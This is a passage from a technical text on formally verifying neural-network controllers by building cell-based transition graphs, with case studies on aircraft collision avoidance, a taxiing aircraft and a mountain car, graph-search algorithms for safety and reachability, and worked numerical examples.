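where c is the centre and the vectors gᵢ are called generators. A linear plant maps a zonotope exactly to another one, because one can simply multiply the centre and the generators by the plant's matrix. Julian and Kochenderfer point to SpaceEx, a tool that uses zonotopes for systems with hundreds of state variables.

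For a non-linear plant, one replaces f with its linear approximation at the centre of the cell and adds a box that contains the approximation error. By Taylor's theorem, the error for one variable with half-width r is at most r²/2 times the largest magnitude of the second derivative in the cell. The sine in the taxiing aircraft's equation produces an error of at most 0.16 mm for headings between 10° and 12°. Halving the width of the cell divides the bound by about four. Unlike a box, the zonotope also captures the fact that a larger heading error goes with a larger next distance.

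Li and colleagues treat the whole closed-loop map as one chain of elementary operations, including sines and products, and propagate linear bounds through all of it. This loses less precision than bounding the network and the plant separately.

### From the computed set to edges

If the computed set is a box on a grid, every combination of the bins it covers is a successor. If the set is a polygon or a zonotope, the program can test each candidate cell and drop those that don't intersect the set. With altitude bins of 5 ft and climb-rate bins of 2 ft/s, the box in the VerticalCAS example touches nine cells and the hexagon touches eight, so the extra inequalities remove one edge.

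In VerticalCAS, where the previous advisory is a mode, each edge leads to the mode of the advisory just issued. The program repeats this for every command in the cell's set and combines the resulting edges. Cells don't depend on one another, so many processors can share the work. The network queries don't depend on the plant, so after changing an assumption about the pilot's acceleration, one can reuse the command sets and recompute only the next states and the edges.

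### Disturbances, delay and motion between readings

A proof covers only the effects included when computing the edges. Bounded disturbances are the easiest to add. Wind, modelling errors or a pilot's uneven response become extra inputs with known ranges, and the computed set must contain the next states for every value in those ranges.

Sensor errors change what the network receives but not where the aircraft is, so the program enlarges the cell when it bounds the network's output and uses the original cell when it bounds the plant's next state. Julian and Kochenderfer did this for HorizontalCAS with position errors of up to 5% of the distance between the aircraft. ReluVal then took about 100 times as long, and the proof failed. In many of the enlarged cells, the network could order either a strong left or a strong right turn, so the graph allowed it to keep reversing the turn until the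 aircraft came too close.

If a pilot may take up to three seconds to respond, the aircraft's next move depends on the last three advisories as well as on its position and speed. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore store with each cell the sequences of recent advisories that can lead to it, and compute the next states for each advisory in the sequence. With nine advisories and a three-second delay, each cell can have up to 9³ = 729 sequences, although many may never occur.

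The states between readings must also be checked. While the command stays constant, the altitude difference s seconds after a reading is h − vs − as²/2. A program can bound this expression for all s from 0 to 1 and compare the result with the unsafe set. The edges still depend only on the states at s = 1. Alternatively, one can require a margin at the readings. Every moment is within half a second of a reading, so if the two aircraft approach each other vertically at no more than 2,500 ft/min, their vertical separation between readings is at most 21 ft less than at the nearest reading.

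The proof treats N as a function of real numbers, but both the verifier and the deployed controller usually round to a limited number of digits. In an example from *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), the expression 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 1 in double precision and 0 in single precision. The order of operations can also change the result, and *TAO* (2025) notes that deployed software does not always keep the same order from one run to the next.

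Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can invalidate proofs in practice. They found inputs that contradicted an exact verifier's results for a trained network. They also built networks for which a bound-propagation verifier gave wrong results. The edge computation relies on the same kind of verifier, although their networks were not controllers.

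The program should round lower bounds down and upper bounds up. It also has to allow for rounding in the controller, either by widening the range of a continuous command or, when the controller chooses from a list, by keeping every command that rounding could give the highest score. On the mountain car, Reluplex's numerical tolerance added three commands to cells, although those commands occur only just outside them. That error was harmless, but omitting a command that does occur could remove an edge that the proof needs.

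### Why unbounded noise is different

If Gaussian noise acts on every state variable, every cell has an edge to the outside cell, because the noise is unbounded. Computing the edges more precisely would not help, because the loop itself is usually not safe for all time.

If the chance of leaving the safe set at the next step is at least ε > 0 from every safe state, then the chance of staying inside for t steps is at most (1 − ε)ᵗ, which tends to zero as t grows. This applies even to a controller that returns a number x exactly to 0 at each step, after which Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 moves it away again. If the safe set is −4 ≤ x ≤ 4, the chance of leaving at each step is about 0.006%. The chance of staying inside is then 53% over 10,000 steps and 0.2% over 100,000 steps, which take 28 hours at one step per second.

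*Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (2022) considers only a finite horizon, on the grounds that a system with unbounded noise eventually enters any unsafe region with probability 1. This does not hold for every such system, because if the noise fades near an equilibrium, the system may stay close to that point forever.

*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) gives a more exact criterion for a continuous plant with a closed and bounded safe set and independent disturbances drawn from a closed and bounded set, every part of which has positive probability. The system has a positive chance of staying safe for ever from some starting state if and only if the safe set contains a non-empty invariant set, which no allowed disturbance can push the system out of. The paper also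 cites a more general result that does not require bounded disturbances, where the condition is a set within which the system stays with probability 1. Gaussian noise added to every variable rules out any such bounded set, so the chance of staying safe for ever is zero.

One response is to choose a cut-off for the noise and prove safety for noise within it. The guarantee then holds only until the noise first exceeds the cut-off. In the example, the noise has a 47% probability of exceeding a cut-off of four standard deviations within 10,000 steps.

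The other response is to put probabilities on the edges and limit the number of steps, as Sun and colleagues did in 2021 for a LiDAR robot with Gaussian noise. For cells c and d, they need an upper bound B(c, d) on the probability of moving from any state in c to d. They pick a value q and compute the noise-free next positions from which the noise would put the robot on the inner side of each face of d with probability at least q. If a solver proves that no state in c leads to such a position, the probability of landing in d from any state in c is below q. A binary search finds a small q for which the proof succeeds, and this q serves as B(c, d).

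Let Rₖ(c) be an upper bound on the probability that a robot starting in c is in an unsafe cell after k steps. R₀ is 1 for unsafe cells and 0 for the others, and

Rₖ₊₁(c) = Σ B(c, d) · Rₖ(d),

where the sum runs over the successors d of c. To bound the chance of having entered an unsafe cell at any time up to step k, one would also have to make the robot stay in an unsafe cell once it enters.

The sum can be far too high, because the bounds B(c, d) may come from different states in c and add up to more than 1. Suppose a cell has three successors with risks of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, each with a bound of 0.9. The sum is 0.54. But the true probabilities add up to 1, so the worst case assigns 0.9 to the most dangerous successor and the remaining 0.1 to the next, which gives 0.29. Sun and colleagues use this correction and also combine successors so far apart that no single state is likely to lead to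 both.

They tested the method on a robot moving in a plane, steered by a network with 32 neurons, and computed bounds for horizons of 3, 6 and 9 steps. The bounds were tighter than those of an earlier method on the same cells. For one cell, they compared the bounds with about 10,000 simulated trajectories. The bounds were always above the simulated risk, as they should be, but the gap grew with the horizon. *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes* (2012) explains that such bounds can't simply be extended to an infinite horizon, because a limit on the error in one step does not, in general, limit the error over infinitely many steps.

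### The vertical collision-avoidance study

Julian and Kochenderfer's March 2019 study of VerticalCAS combines most of these elements. The system must prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 ft vertically and 500 ft horizontally of each other. Its state consists of the 40-second countdown, the altitude difference, the climb rate of the aircraft that carries the system and the previous advisory. The other aircraft flies level.

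Each of the nine networks, one per previous advisory, has five hidden layers of 20 neurons. The grid has 230 bins for altitude, which are narrower near zero, and 43 for climb rate. Combined with 41 countdown values and nine previous advisories, these bins give 3.65 million cells. Checking nine possible advisories in each cell took 32.8 million Reluplex queries and 175 CPU-hours, or about 0.02 s per query.

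Julian and Kochenderfer assume that a pilot without an active warning accelerates up or down by at most g/8. After an ordinary advisory to climb or descend, the pilot accelerates at between g/4 and g/3 until the aircraft complies. After a strengthened advisory, the pilot accelerates at g/3. The search starts from all cells with 40 seconds left on the countdown and no active warning. When the countdown reaches zero, no reachable cell lies within 100 ft of the other aircraft, so the networks are safe under these assumptions.

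The proof fails if the pilot may accelerate at up to g/2. The reachable cells then overlap the collision zone, so the result is inconclusive.

It also fails with a reaction delay of up to three seconds, and Julian and Kochenderfer describe how things could go wrong. Suppose the aircraft is slightly below the other one and the system advises a descent. The pilot, still following an older advisory, climbs past the other aircraft. The system now advises a climb, but the pilot has begun to follow the earlier instruction to descend. The cycle can repeat until the two aircraft are too close.

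The remedy is to penalise a second reversal of the advisory. The analysis treats this penalty as a ban. The nodes also record the number of reversals, and the system keeps its previous advisory whenever the network would reverse it a second time. With this change, the proof succeeds again despite the three-second delay, but it applies only to the networks combined with the added rule.

All these results cover at most 40 seconds, because the countdown leaves the graph without cycles. The proof does not cover the time after the countdown ends, when the two aircraft may still be flying side by side, or cases where an aircraft first appears with less than 40 seconds to go.

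In the December paper, Julian and Kochenderfer close both gaps. At every step, they add the cells with the highest and lowest altitude differences to the reachable set, so that another aircraft may appear from above or below at any time. They also keep the countdown at zero once it reaches zero, which creates cycles in the graph, and continue computing reachable cells. After 29 more seconds, the reachable set stops changing. No transition leaves this set and it contains no collision cells, so the system is safe for all time under the model's assumptions.

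This version uses slightly larger networks, a different grid and a different pilot model. ReluVal answered its 52.5 million queries in 5.54 CPU-hours, about 50 times faster per query than Reluplex in March. Julian and Kochenderfer first assume that each advisory to climb or descend produces one fixed acceleration, with a magnitude of 12.2 or 13.4 ft/s², and that without a warning the pilot accelerates by at most 3 ft/s². They then widen all these limits by δ until the proof fails.

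| δ (ft/s²) | Smallest separation when the countdown ends | Smallest separation once the set stops changing | Proved safe for all time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 ft | 530 ft | yes |
| 1 | 375 ft | 530 ft | yes |
| 2 | 215 ft | 510 ft | yes |
| 3 | 200 ft | 510 ft | yes |
| 4 | 113 ft | 420 ft | yes |
| 5 | 101 ft | 420 ft | yes |
| 6 | 12 ft | – | no |

The analysis checks the separation once per second. With δ = 3 or less, the aircraft are at least 100 ft farther apart than the limit when the countdown ends, more than the 21 ft they could lose between checks. With δ = 4 or 5, the margin is 13 ft or 1 ft, so proving safety between checks would need a separate analysis.

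## Deciding safety on the graph

Once a program has computed the edges, it has to find out whether any path leads from an initial cell to an unsafe one. Three searches can do this, and they take little time compared with the earlier stages. On the mountain car, Julian and Kochenderfer computed the reachable cells in a couple of seconds, far less time than the network queries took.

### Three searches

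The forward search collects every cell that the initial cells can lead to.

1. Put the initial cells in a set R and in a queue.
2. Take a cell off the queue. If it is unsafe, stop without a proof. Otherwise add each successor that is not yet in R to both R and the queue.
3. Repeat step 2 until the queue is empty. The loop is then safe for all time.

Each cell enters the queue at most once, and the program looks at each edge at most once, so the running time is proportional to the number of nodes plus the number of edges. The forward search uses only the edges of cells it reaches, so a program can compute edges on demand and never query the network about the remaining cells. The answer covers only the set of initial cells from which the search starts.

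The backward search starts from the danger and follows the edges in reverse.

1. Put the unsafe cells, including the outside cell, in a set B and in a queue.
2. Take a cell off the queue and add each predecessor that is not yet in B to both B and the queue.
3. Repeat step 2 until the queue is empty. Every cell not in B is safe.

The running time is again linear in nodes plus edges, but the program must first compute all the edges and list them by the cell where they end. In return, a single run classifies every cell, so it covers any choice of initial states.

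Katz and colleagues write the backward search as a recursion. An unsafe cell has the value F(c) = 1, and any other cell has the largest value among its successors:

F(c) = max { F(d) : c → d }.

If the graph has cycles, this equation can have several solutions. For example, a harmless cell whose only successor is itself can have the value 0 or 1. The correct solution is the smallest one. To find it, a program starts with 1 at the unsafe cells and 0 everywhere else, and raises values until nothing changes. Because every cell has at least one successor, no value would fall if the program started with 1 everywhere, and the analysis would not certify any cell as safe.

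The third search begins with all the cells that are not themselves unsafe and removes those that could let a trajectory escape.

1. Let S be the set of all cells that are not unsafe.
2. Find a cell in S with an edge to a node that is not in S, and delete that cell from S.
3. Repeat step 2 until no such cell remains.

Deleting a cell can affect only its predecessors. If the program checks just those after each deletion, it looks at each edge once, and the running time is linear here too. Scanning all of S again after every deletion would be slow, because each scan might find only one cell to delete.

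### Why deletion and backward search agree

The deletion search removes exactly the cells that the backward search adds to B. It deletes a cell only if the cell has an edge to an unsafe cell or to a cell deleted earlier, so by induction every deleted cell has a path to an unsafe cell. Conversely, every cell with a path to an unsafe cell is deleted. If such a cell survived, its path would start in S and end at an unsafe cell outside S, so one of the path's edges would lead out of S and the search would not have stopped.

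The surviving set S is closed, since no edge leads out of it. It is also the largest closed set without unsafe cells. Suppose the search deletes some cells from another closed set K that has no unsafe cells. The first of these cells to be deleted must have an edge to an unsafe or already deleted cell. But all its successors lie in K, which has no unsafe cells and had lost none before then. This is a contradiction, so S contains all of K.

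The forward search, when run to completion, finds the smallest closed set that contains the initial cells. It succeeds exactly when all the initial cells lie in S. Any closed set that contains the initial cells and lies inside S also proves safety, so a designer can choose a small invariant set to bound the system's future states more tightly or a large one to cover more starting states.

Deletion is the more general of the two methods because it also works before a controller has been chosen. Sun and Shoukry divide the possible controllers into families and compute separate edges for each family. Their search deletes a cell only if every family has an edge from it to an obstacle or a deleted cell. In their illustration, one of two families may lead from cell q₁ to the obstacle but the other does not, so the search keeps q₁ and the designer must use the second family there. A plain backward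 search over all the edges would reject q₁. With a single family, the two searches again give the same result.

### When to stop

Many programs run the forward search one time step at a time. Let C₀ be the set of initial cells and let Cₜ₊₁ contain all successors of the cells in Cₜ. The separate sets help answer questions about timing. Julian and Kochenderfer's March algorithm computes these sets up to a chosen step T and returns all of them. A proof for all time needs a stopping rule, and the obvious one, stopping when Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ, has two faults.

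The stopping rule may never apply. Suppose cell a leads only to b and b leads only to a. Starting from a, the sets alternate between {a} and {b}, so the program runs forever even though the system is safe.

The rule also doesn't cover the earlier steps. Suppose a leads to c and to the outside cell, and c leads only to itself. The outside cell has no outgoing edges, so the sets are {a}, {c, outside}, {c}, {c}. The last set contains no unsafe cell, even though a trajectory from a may already have left the grid. A program that inspects only the last set would wrongly report a proof of safety.

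ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues' published routine builds each set afresh from the successors of the previous one, continues until two consecutive sets are equal, and returns only the last. This is reasonable for their forward search, because they want to know where a taxiing aircraft ends up, and their sets shrink towards the centreline until they stop changing.

The method runs the same routine on the reversed graph to find the unsafe cells, but the printed rule can then give a badly wrong answer. Suppose a leads to b, b leads to the outside cell, and nothing leads to a. Working backwards, the sets are {outside}, {b}, {a}, ∅, ∅. The routine returns the empty set, which would mean that no cell is dangerous. This doesn't happen if every unsafe cell has an edge to itself, because each set then contains the one before. A program may well include such edges, but the printed rule is sound for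 the backward search only if it does.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses an inclusion test. The test certifies a controller for all time if, at some step t, the next set Cₜ₊₁ lies inside Cₜ and no state reached so far is unsafe, including the states between readings. The first condition covers all later steps because it means that Cₜ is closed, and the second covers the earlier ones. Equality is a special case of inclusion, but when the sets are shrinking, the inclusion test succeeds at once, whereas the equality test succeeds only after they stop shrinking.

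The inclusion test can also run forever, as it would on the two cells that lead to each other. Kresse and colleagues therefore set a limit of T steps. If the test has not succeeded by then, their program certifies safety only up to step T.

Comparing each new set with the union of all earlier ones solves this problem. On a finite graph, the union C₀ ∪ C₁ ∪ … ∪ Cₜ either gains a cell at the next step or never grows again, so it stops growing after at most as many steps as there are cells. The final union is the set R from the forward search, built up one layer at a time.

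| Stop when | Stops on every finite graph | Safe for all time if |
|---|---|---|
| Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ | no | no set up to Cₜ contains an unsafe cell |
| Cₜ₊₁ lies inside Cₜ | no | no set up to Cₜ contains an unsafe cell |
| Cₜ₊₁ lies inside C₀ ∪ … ∪ Cₜ | yes | no set up to Cₜ contains an unsafe cell |

One could also store every earlier set and stop when any of them recurs. This must eventually happen because a finite graph has only finitely many sets of cells, but it can take far longer. For example, if 17 cells form four separate rings of 2, 3, 5 and 7, and the starting set has one cell in each ring, the accumulated union contains all 17 cells after six steps, but no set recurs until step 210.

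The union is guaranteed to stop growing only if the cells are fixed in advance, so this guarantee does not extend to the template-polyhedra search of Bacci and colleagues.

The step-by-step sets always settle in one common case, when the initial set is closed. C₁ then lies inside C₀, and each later set lies inside the one before. Bailon, Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing High-dimensional Dynamics by Combinatorial-Topological Methods on a Latent Space*, state this as a general property of such graphs. In this case, the program can safely stop iterating when two consecutive sets are equal, provided it has also checked C₀ for unsafe cells.

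### A worked example

Consider a plant with a single state variable x and the next state 1.2x + u. Without control, x grows by 20% per step. The network computes

u = 0.3 ReLU(−x) − 0.3 ReLU(x) = −0.3x,

and the loop is unsafe if |x| exceeds 2. The closed-loop map is 0.9x, so every trajectory that starts between −2 and 2 shrinks towards 0.

Suppose that a program bounds the command first and the plant afterwards. In the cell [a, b], the command lies between −0.3b and −0.3a. Interval arithmetic then puts the next state in

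[1.2a − 0.3b, 1.2b − 0.3a].

This set is 1.5 times as wide as the cell, whereas the true set of next states is 0.9 times as wide, because the program combined the largest x with the command for the smallest x. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, by Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), calls the excess within a single control step the one-step error. They find the same cause in the taxiing problem, where the earlier analysis paired the largest heading error with the largest steering angle.

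The table gives the results for cells of width 1 and 0.5. Each cell includes both end points, and the cells on the negative side are mirror images of those on the positive side.

| Cell | True next states | Computed next states | Successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2] | [0.9, 1.8] | [0.6, 2.1] | [0, 1], [1, 2], outside |
| [0, 1] | [0, 0.9] | [−0.3, 1.2] | [−1, 0], [0, 1], [1, 2] |
| [1.5, 2] | [1.35, 1.8] | [1.2, 1.95] | [1, 1.5], [1.5, 2] |
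| [1, 1.5] | [0.9, 1.35] | [0.75, 1.5] | [0.5, 1], [1, 1.5], [1.5, 2] |
| [0.5, 1] | [0.45, 0.9] | [0.3, 1.05] | [0, 0.5], [0.5, 1], [1, 1.5] |
| [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.45] | [−0.15, 0.6] | [−0.5, 0], [0, 0.5], [0.5, 1] |

With cells of width 1, the deletion search first removes [1, 2] and its mirror image, because their computed sets extend to 2.1 and −2.1. Next it removes [0, 1], which has an edge to [1, 2], and likewise [−1, 0]. Nothing is left. The backward search adds the same cells to B in the same order, and a forward search from [0, 1] finds the path

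[0, 1] → [1, 2] → outside.

Both of its edges are spurious transitions. No state in [0, 1] moves above 0.9, and no state in [1, 2] moves above 1.8.

With cells of width 0.5, no computed set extends beyond 1.95 in either direction. The deletion search removes no cells, so all eight form a closed set and the loop is safe for all time from every state between −2 and 2.

The width at which the proof starts to work follows from the outermost cell, [2 − w, 2], where w is the width. The upper end of its computed set is

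1.2 × 2 − 0.3(2 − w) = 1.8 + 0.3w.

Here 1.8 is the largest state that the system can reach, and 0.3w is the error. The proof needs 1.8 + 0.3w ≤ 2, so w can be at most 2/3. Six equal cells therefore suffice in exact arithmetic, but their outermost computed set ends at exactly 2, so a program that rounds upper bounds up would report a leak.

Li and colleagues bound the network and the plant together. Doing so here would recover the map 0.9x exactly, because x does not change sign within any of these cells. Cells of width 1 would then be enough.

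The distance between the computed sets and the edge of the closed set also shows how much model error the proof can tolerate. Bailon and colleagues define the tolerance of a set as the largest distance by which its image can be enlarged and still stay inside the set. Any continuous map that differs from the original by less than this keeps the set invariant. For the interval from −2 to 2, the true tolerance is 0.2, but the computed sets for cells of width 0.5 guarantee only 0.05.

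### Where the system can settle

The searches show that a trajectory stays within a closed set, but not where in the set it ends up. To find that, one can divide the graph into strongly connected components, which are maximal sets of cells in which every cell has a path to every other. Each cell belongs to exactly one component, which may contain only that cell.

A path that leaves a component can never return to it, because the cells it visited in between would then belong to that component. Shrinking every component to a single node therefore gives a graph without cycles, called the condensation graph. An infinite path can move between components only finitely many times, so it eventually stays in one component. That component must contain at least one edge, possibly just a self-loop (an edge from a cell to itself). Components with an edge are called recurrent.

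Every trajectory of the real system that never leaves the grid follows a path in the graph, so it too eventually stays within the cells of one recurrent component. A trajectory can stay in cells outside these components only for a finite time. *Persistent Homology of Morse Decompositions in Combinatorial Dynamics* (2018) proves that the recurrent components give the finest division of the graph's long-run behaviour into pieces that a path cannot return to after leaving.

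Finding the components also takes linear time. *Rigorously Characterizing Dynamics with Machine Learning* (2025) names two standard methods, Tarjan's algorithm and the Kosaraju–Sharir algorithm. Tarjan's algorithm completes a component only after completing all the components it leads to. A program can also use this order to decide safety, marking each component as dangerous if it contains an unsafe cell or has an edge to a component already marked. Every closed set consists of whole components and everything they lead to, so if the designer changes the unsafe set, the program can keep the components and repeat only the marking.

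*Morse Graphs* (Vieira, Granados and colleagues, 2022) applies this analysis to robot controllers. The method divides the state space into a uniform grid and simulates a short motion from every corner of every cell. Like Tabbara and colleagues, Vieira and colleagues use the Lipschitz constant to draw a ball around each end point, and they add an edge to every cell that a ball touches. Their version of Tarjan's algorithm computes each cell's successors once and does not store the full graph.

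The Morse graph contains only the recurrent components, with edges showing which can lead to which. In the examples of Vieira and colleagues, it has at most some tens of nodes. The system can settle permanently in a component that leads to no other. If that component is also the only recurrent one that some cell can reach, every trajectory from that cell must eventually enter it. All such cells together form a guaranteed part of the component's region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the system ends up there.

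When trajectories may leave the grid, Vieira and colleagues add a cell for everything outside it. They then remove from each region of attraction the cells that the analysis assigns to this outside cell.

They compare the result with a neural Lyapunov method, which estimates the region of attraction by training a network to represent a function that decreases along trajectories. The table shows their three controllers that involve reinforcement learning. The acrobot is a two-link pendulum with a motor at the joint between the links, and a conventional controller takes over from its learned one near the goal. The percentages are shares of a region of attraction that Vieira and colleagues estimated with long simulations.

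| System | State variables | Found by Morse graph | Found by neural Lyapunov method | Simulation steps, Morse graph | Simulation steps, neural Lyapunov method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 98.5% | 30.2% | 6.6 million | 341.9 million |
| Car | 3 | 100% | 91.5% | 520 million | 704.6 million |
| Acrobot | 4 | 98.75% | 13.8% | 2.1 billion | 533 million |

The Morse graph found more in every case, though for the acrobot it needed about four times as many simulation steps. These regions are proved only if the Lipschitz constant is a true upper bound. Vieira and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the constant is only estimated, so for a controller known only through simulation, the result is strong evidence but not a proof.

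A recurrent component shows where the system *may* settle, but it may contain no real recurrence. On a coarse grid, the learned car controller had a large ring-shaped component, because the car sometimes reaches the goal facing the wrong way and drives a loop to correct its heading. On a finer grid, the analysis could distinguish this long manoeuvre from endless circling, and the component shrank. For a conventional linear controller on the same car, the grid was so coarse that a single component filled 74% of the state space and the method identified none of the region of attraction.

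The example with cells of width 0.5 has the same weakness. Its computed edges lead outwards as well as inwards, so all eight cells form one component. The graph proves that x stays between −2 and 2, but it does not show that x tends to 0. Edges from the exact map would give seven recurrent components. The two cells that meet at 0 would form one, and each of the other six would form its own, with a self-loop. Every path between components would lead inwards.

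Bailon and colleagues describe two ways to check whether a component is real. One is to divide its cells further. If the component disappears, the system cannot stay there forever. The other is to use the graph to compute the Conley index, a topological invariant. If the index is not trivial, the component contains a set of states that the map carries exactly onto itself. A trivial index does not rule out such a set. In one of their population models, the state with no animals is a fixed point, yet the index of its component is trivial.

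### Arriving at a goal

Self-loops make no difference to a safety proof. If a path to an unsafe cell includes a self-loop, removing the loop leaves a path to the same cell. Self-loops don't affect the deletion search either, since an edge from a cell to itself doesn't lead out of any set that contains the cell.

Self-loops matter when the requirement is that the system must eventually reach a goal. A path in the graph can stay in a cell with a self-loop forever, so the graph cannot be used to prove that the system reaches the goal. In the worked example, the cell [1.5, 2] has a self-loop because some states in it, such as 1.9, move to another state in the same cell, in this case 1.71. Every real trajectory leaves this cell within three steps, since even one that starts at 2 goes through 1.8 and 1.62 to 1.458. But the graph records only that a state in the cell can stay there for one more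 step.

Longer cycles cause the same trouble. Proving arrival from every cell requires that the part of the graph outside the goal contain no cycles and no edge to the outside cell. Every path then reaches the goal, and the length of the longest path limits how many steps this can take.

Such a proof often needs many more cells. Suppose the goal in the worked example is to bring x between −0.5 and 0.5. With separate bounds on the command and the plant, a positive cell [a, b] has no self-loop only if 1.2b − 0.3a < a, so b must be less than about 1.083a. Covering the range from 0.5 to 2 takes at least 18 such cells, and the negative side needs as many again, whereas six cells were enough to prove safety. A cell that contains 0 always has a self-loop, however small it is, because 0 is a fixed point, so the goal has to include a neighbourhood of 0.

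In March 2019, Julian and Kochenderfer proved that the mountain car reaches its goal. The car starts in a valley and its engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill, so the network must rock it back and forth to gain speed. They took all the cells as the initial set and computed the successors step by step, splitting any cell that was its own successor. The slope near the top, for example, needed small cells because the engine only just overcomes gravity there. With larger cells, the analysis would have shown the car stuck on the hillside. The reachable set shrank until it contained only the goal, which proves that the car gets there from every starting position and speed.

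Julian and Kochenderfer then added a disturbance of up to w to the network's command, which is −1, 0 or 1. The proof succeeded up to w = 0.25. In 10,000 simulations from random starting states, with the disturbance always working against the engine, the car reached the goal for every w below 0.5. They attribute part of the gap to over-approximation and expect smaller cells to narrow it.

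## Spurious transitions and how they accumulate

Cai and colleagues identify two sources of the spurious transitions and paths that make proofs fail. One-step error is the excess within a single control step, and multi-step error is the excess added each time a program replaces a computed set with all the cells that set touches. They measured the effect of both on the taxiing aircraft, which several groups have used as a test case.

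### The taxiing experiment

The aircraft in Katz and colleagues' experiment is a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan with a camera on its right wing. The images come from X-Plane 11, a flight simulator. A program crops each image and shrinks it to 8 × 16 grey pixels. From these 128 numbers, a neural network estimates the distance p from the centreline in metres and the heading error θ in degrees. The steering angle, also in degrees, is

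φ = −0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂,

where p̂ and θ̂ are the two estimates. An aircraft 10 m from the centreline and parallel to it therefore steers back at 7.4°. During each one-second control period, the steering stays fixed while the model updates the position and heading every 0.05 s, which is more accurate than the single one-second step in the formulas used earlier.

The grid covers distances from −11 to 11 m and headings from −30° to 30°. With 128 bins for each variable, it has 16,384 cells, each about 0.17 m by 0.47°.

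A grid over the images themselves would be infeasible, because even two bins per pixel would give 2¹²⁸ cells, and nobody can write down which combinations of pixels look like a runway. Katz and colleagues therefore replaced the camera with a generator, a network that produces an image from the state and two extra numbers representing whatever else changes the picture. They trained it as a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a second network learns to tell generated images from training images while the generator learns to produce images that the second network mistakes for training images. The training set had 10,000 images from a 200 m stretch of one runway.

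Their first generator had a convolutional design that most verifiers could not handle, so they trained a smaller ReLU network with four hidden layers of 256 neurons to reproduce its images. They rejected another small network, trained directly against the second network, because it mostly produced views between two dashes.

Joining the generator to the controller gives one network with four inputs: p, θ and the two extra numbers. For each cell, a verifier finds the smallest and largest steering angles over all states in the cell and all values of the extra numbers between −0.8 and 0.8. The generator was trained on values between −1 and 1, but Katz and colleagues narrowed the range because images near its ends often had visible flaws. The extra numbers have no cells of their own, so they can take any value in the narrower range at every step of the analysis.

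Katz and colleagues checked two properties. The first is that the aircraft never leaves the runway, whose edges are 10 m from the centreline. The backward search proved this for every starting distance on the runway, provided the heading error is reasonably small. It was inconclusive for cells near the edge where the aircraft points outwards. From those cells the aircraft probably does leave the runway, because it has too little time to turn.

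The second property is that the controller guides the aircraft towards the centreline. A forward search started from all cells on the runway with a heading error of up to 10°. The reachable set shrank to a small region around the centreline and stopped changing after 16 s. Both results hold for unlimited time.

### What a proof about generated images leaves open

The proofs cover every image that the generator can produce with the extra numbers in the chosen range, but no others. Almost every camera image is outside that set, because a generated image will hardly ever match it in all 128 pixels. The guarantee does not extend to a camera image just because it is close to a generated one, since a neural network can respond differently to two images that look alike.

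Katz and colleagues measured the distance from each training image to the nearest image that the generator can produce. A distance of 1 corresponds to one pixel changing from white to black, though the difference is usually spread over the whole image. This helped them choose between generators, but it gives little information about conditions missing from the training data. They left other weather and times of day to future work, along with adding pixel noise to the generated images. If the noise were large enough that adding it to generated images could produce every camera image, the proof would cover those camera images too.

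*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) is the latest attempt at a better substitute for the camera. It uses a world model, a network that learns to generate what a system would observe. The network takes the state and a few extra inputs, which can be physical quantities. In a driving example, the extra input is the altitude of the sun, between 0° and 90°. A proof would then cover a range of conditions that an engineer can name, whereas the extra inputs of a GAN have no direct physical meaning.

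On 1,002 taxiing images kept out of the world model's training, a model with 231,000 parameters had a root-mean-square pixel error of 0.032, on a scale from 0 to 1. The generator of Katz and colleagues, which is about the same size, had an error of 0.041, although it had indirectly learned from these images. Each model produced only one image per state, with its extra inputs at the middle of their ranges, so the test measures how good a typical image is. It does not measure whether the full set of generated images covers what the camera may record, and a safety proof depends on that coverage.

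Akinwande and colleagues did not repeat the taxiing proof with their model. They acknowledge that they trained and tested it on simulated images and that no formal guarantee links the model to the camera it replaces.

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) leaves out images and instead uses measured errors in the taxiing network's estimates of position and heading. It computes the states from which errors within a chosen range could drive the aircraft off the runway. Widening the range to cover more of the measured errors makes the guarantee stronger but harder to obtain, and the guarantee still does not hold if an error exceeds the range.

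### Where the excess comes from

The two errors are easiest to see in a single cell, such as the one with p between 4.98 and 5.16 m and θ between 0° and 0.47°. If the network estimates p and θ perfectly, the steering angle φ lies between −4.02° and −3.69°. As before, the heading changes by tan φ radians in one second.

| | Next heading | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|
| True range | −3.82° to −3.43° | 0.4° |
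| Computed from separate bounds on heading and steering | −4.03° to −3.22° | 0.8° |
| All the cells that the computed range touches | −4.22° to −2.81° | 1.4° |

The first increase, from 0.4° to 0.8°, is one-step error. To get the upper end of −3.22°, the program adds the gentlest steering in the cell to the largest heading. But the gentlest steering occurs at a heading of 0°, and the controller steers harder at the largest heading. The program combines the two because the bounds on the command do not record which state produced each command.

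Enclosing the result in a box adds more one-step error. The true next states form a narrow, slanted region, as in VerticalCAS, so the corners of the box contain states that the system cannot reach in that step.

The second increase, from 0.8° to 1.4°, is multi-step error. The computed range touches three bins, and the next step starts from every state in those bins. An aircraft that arrives with a heading of −3.8° can therefore continue in the graph as if it had arrived at −2.81°, having turned back about a degree less than it did. This can happen at every step, always in the unfavourable direction.

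One-step error creates spurious transitions. Multi-step error creates spurious paths, and it would do so even if every edge were real.

Whether these errors grow or level off depends on the controller. Suppose that it removes a fraction κ of any deviation per second and that one step lasts δ seconds. Let h be the width of a cell. In one dimension, replacing a set with whole cells moves its outer end by at most h, so in the worst case the largest deviation D in the reachable set follows

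Dₜ₊₁ = (1 − κδ)Dₜ + h,

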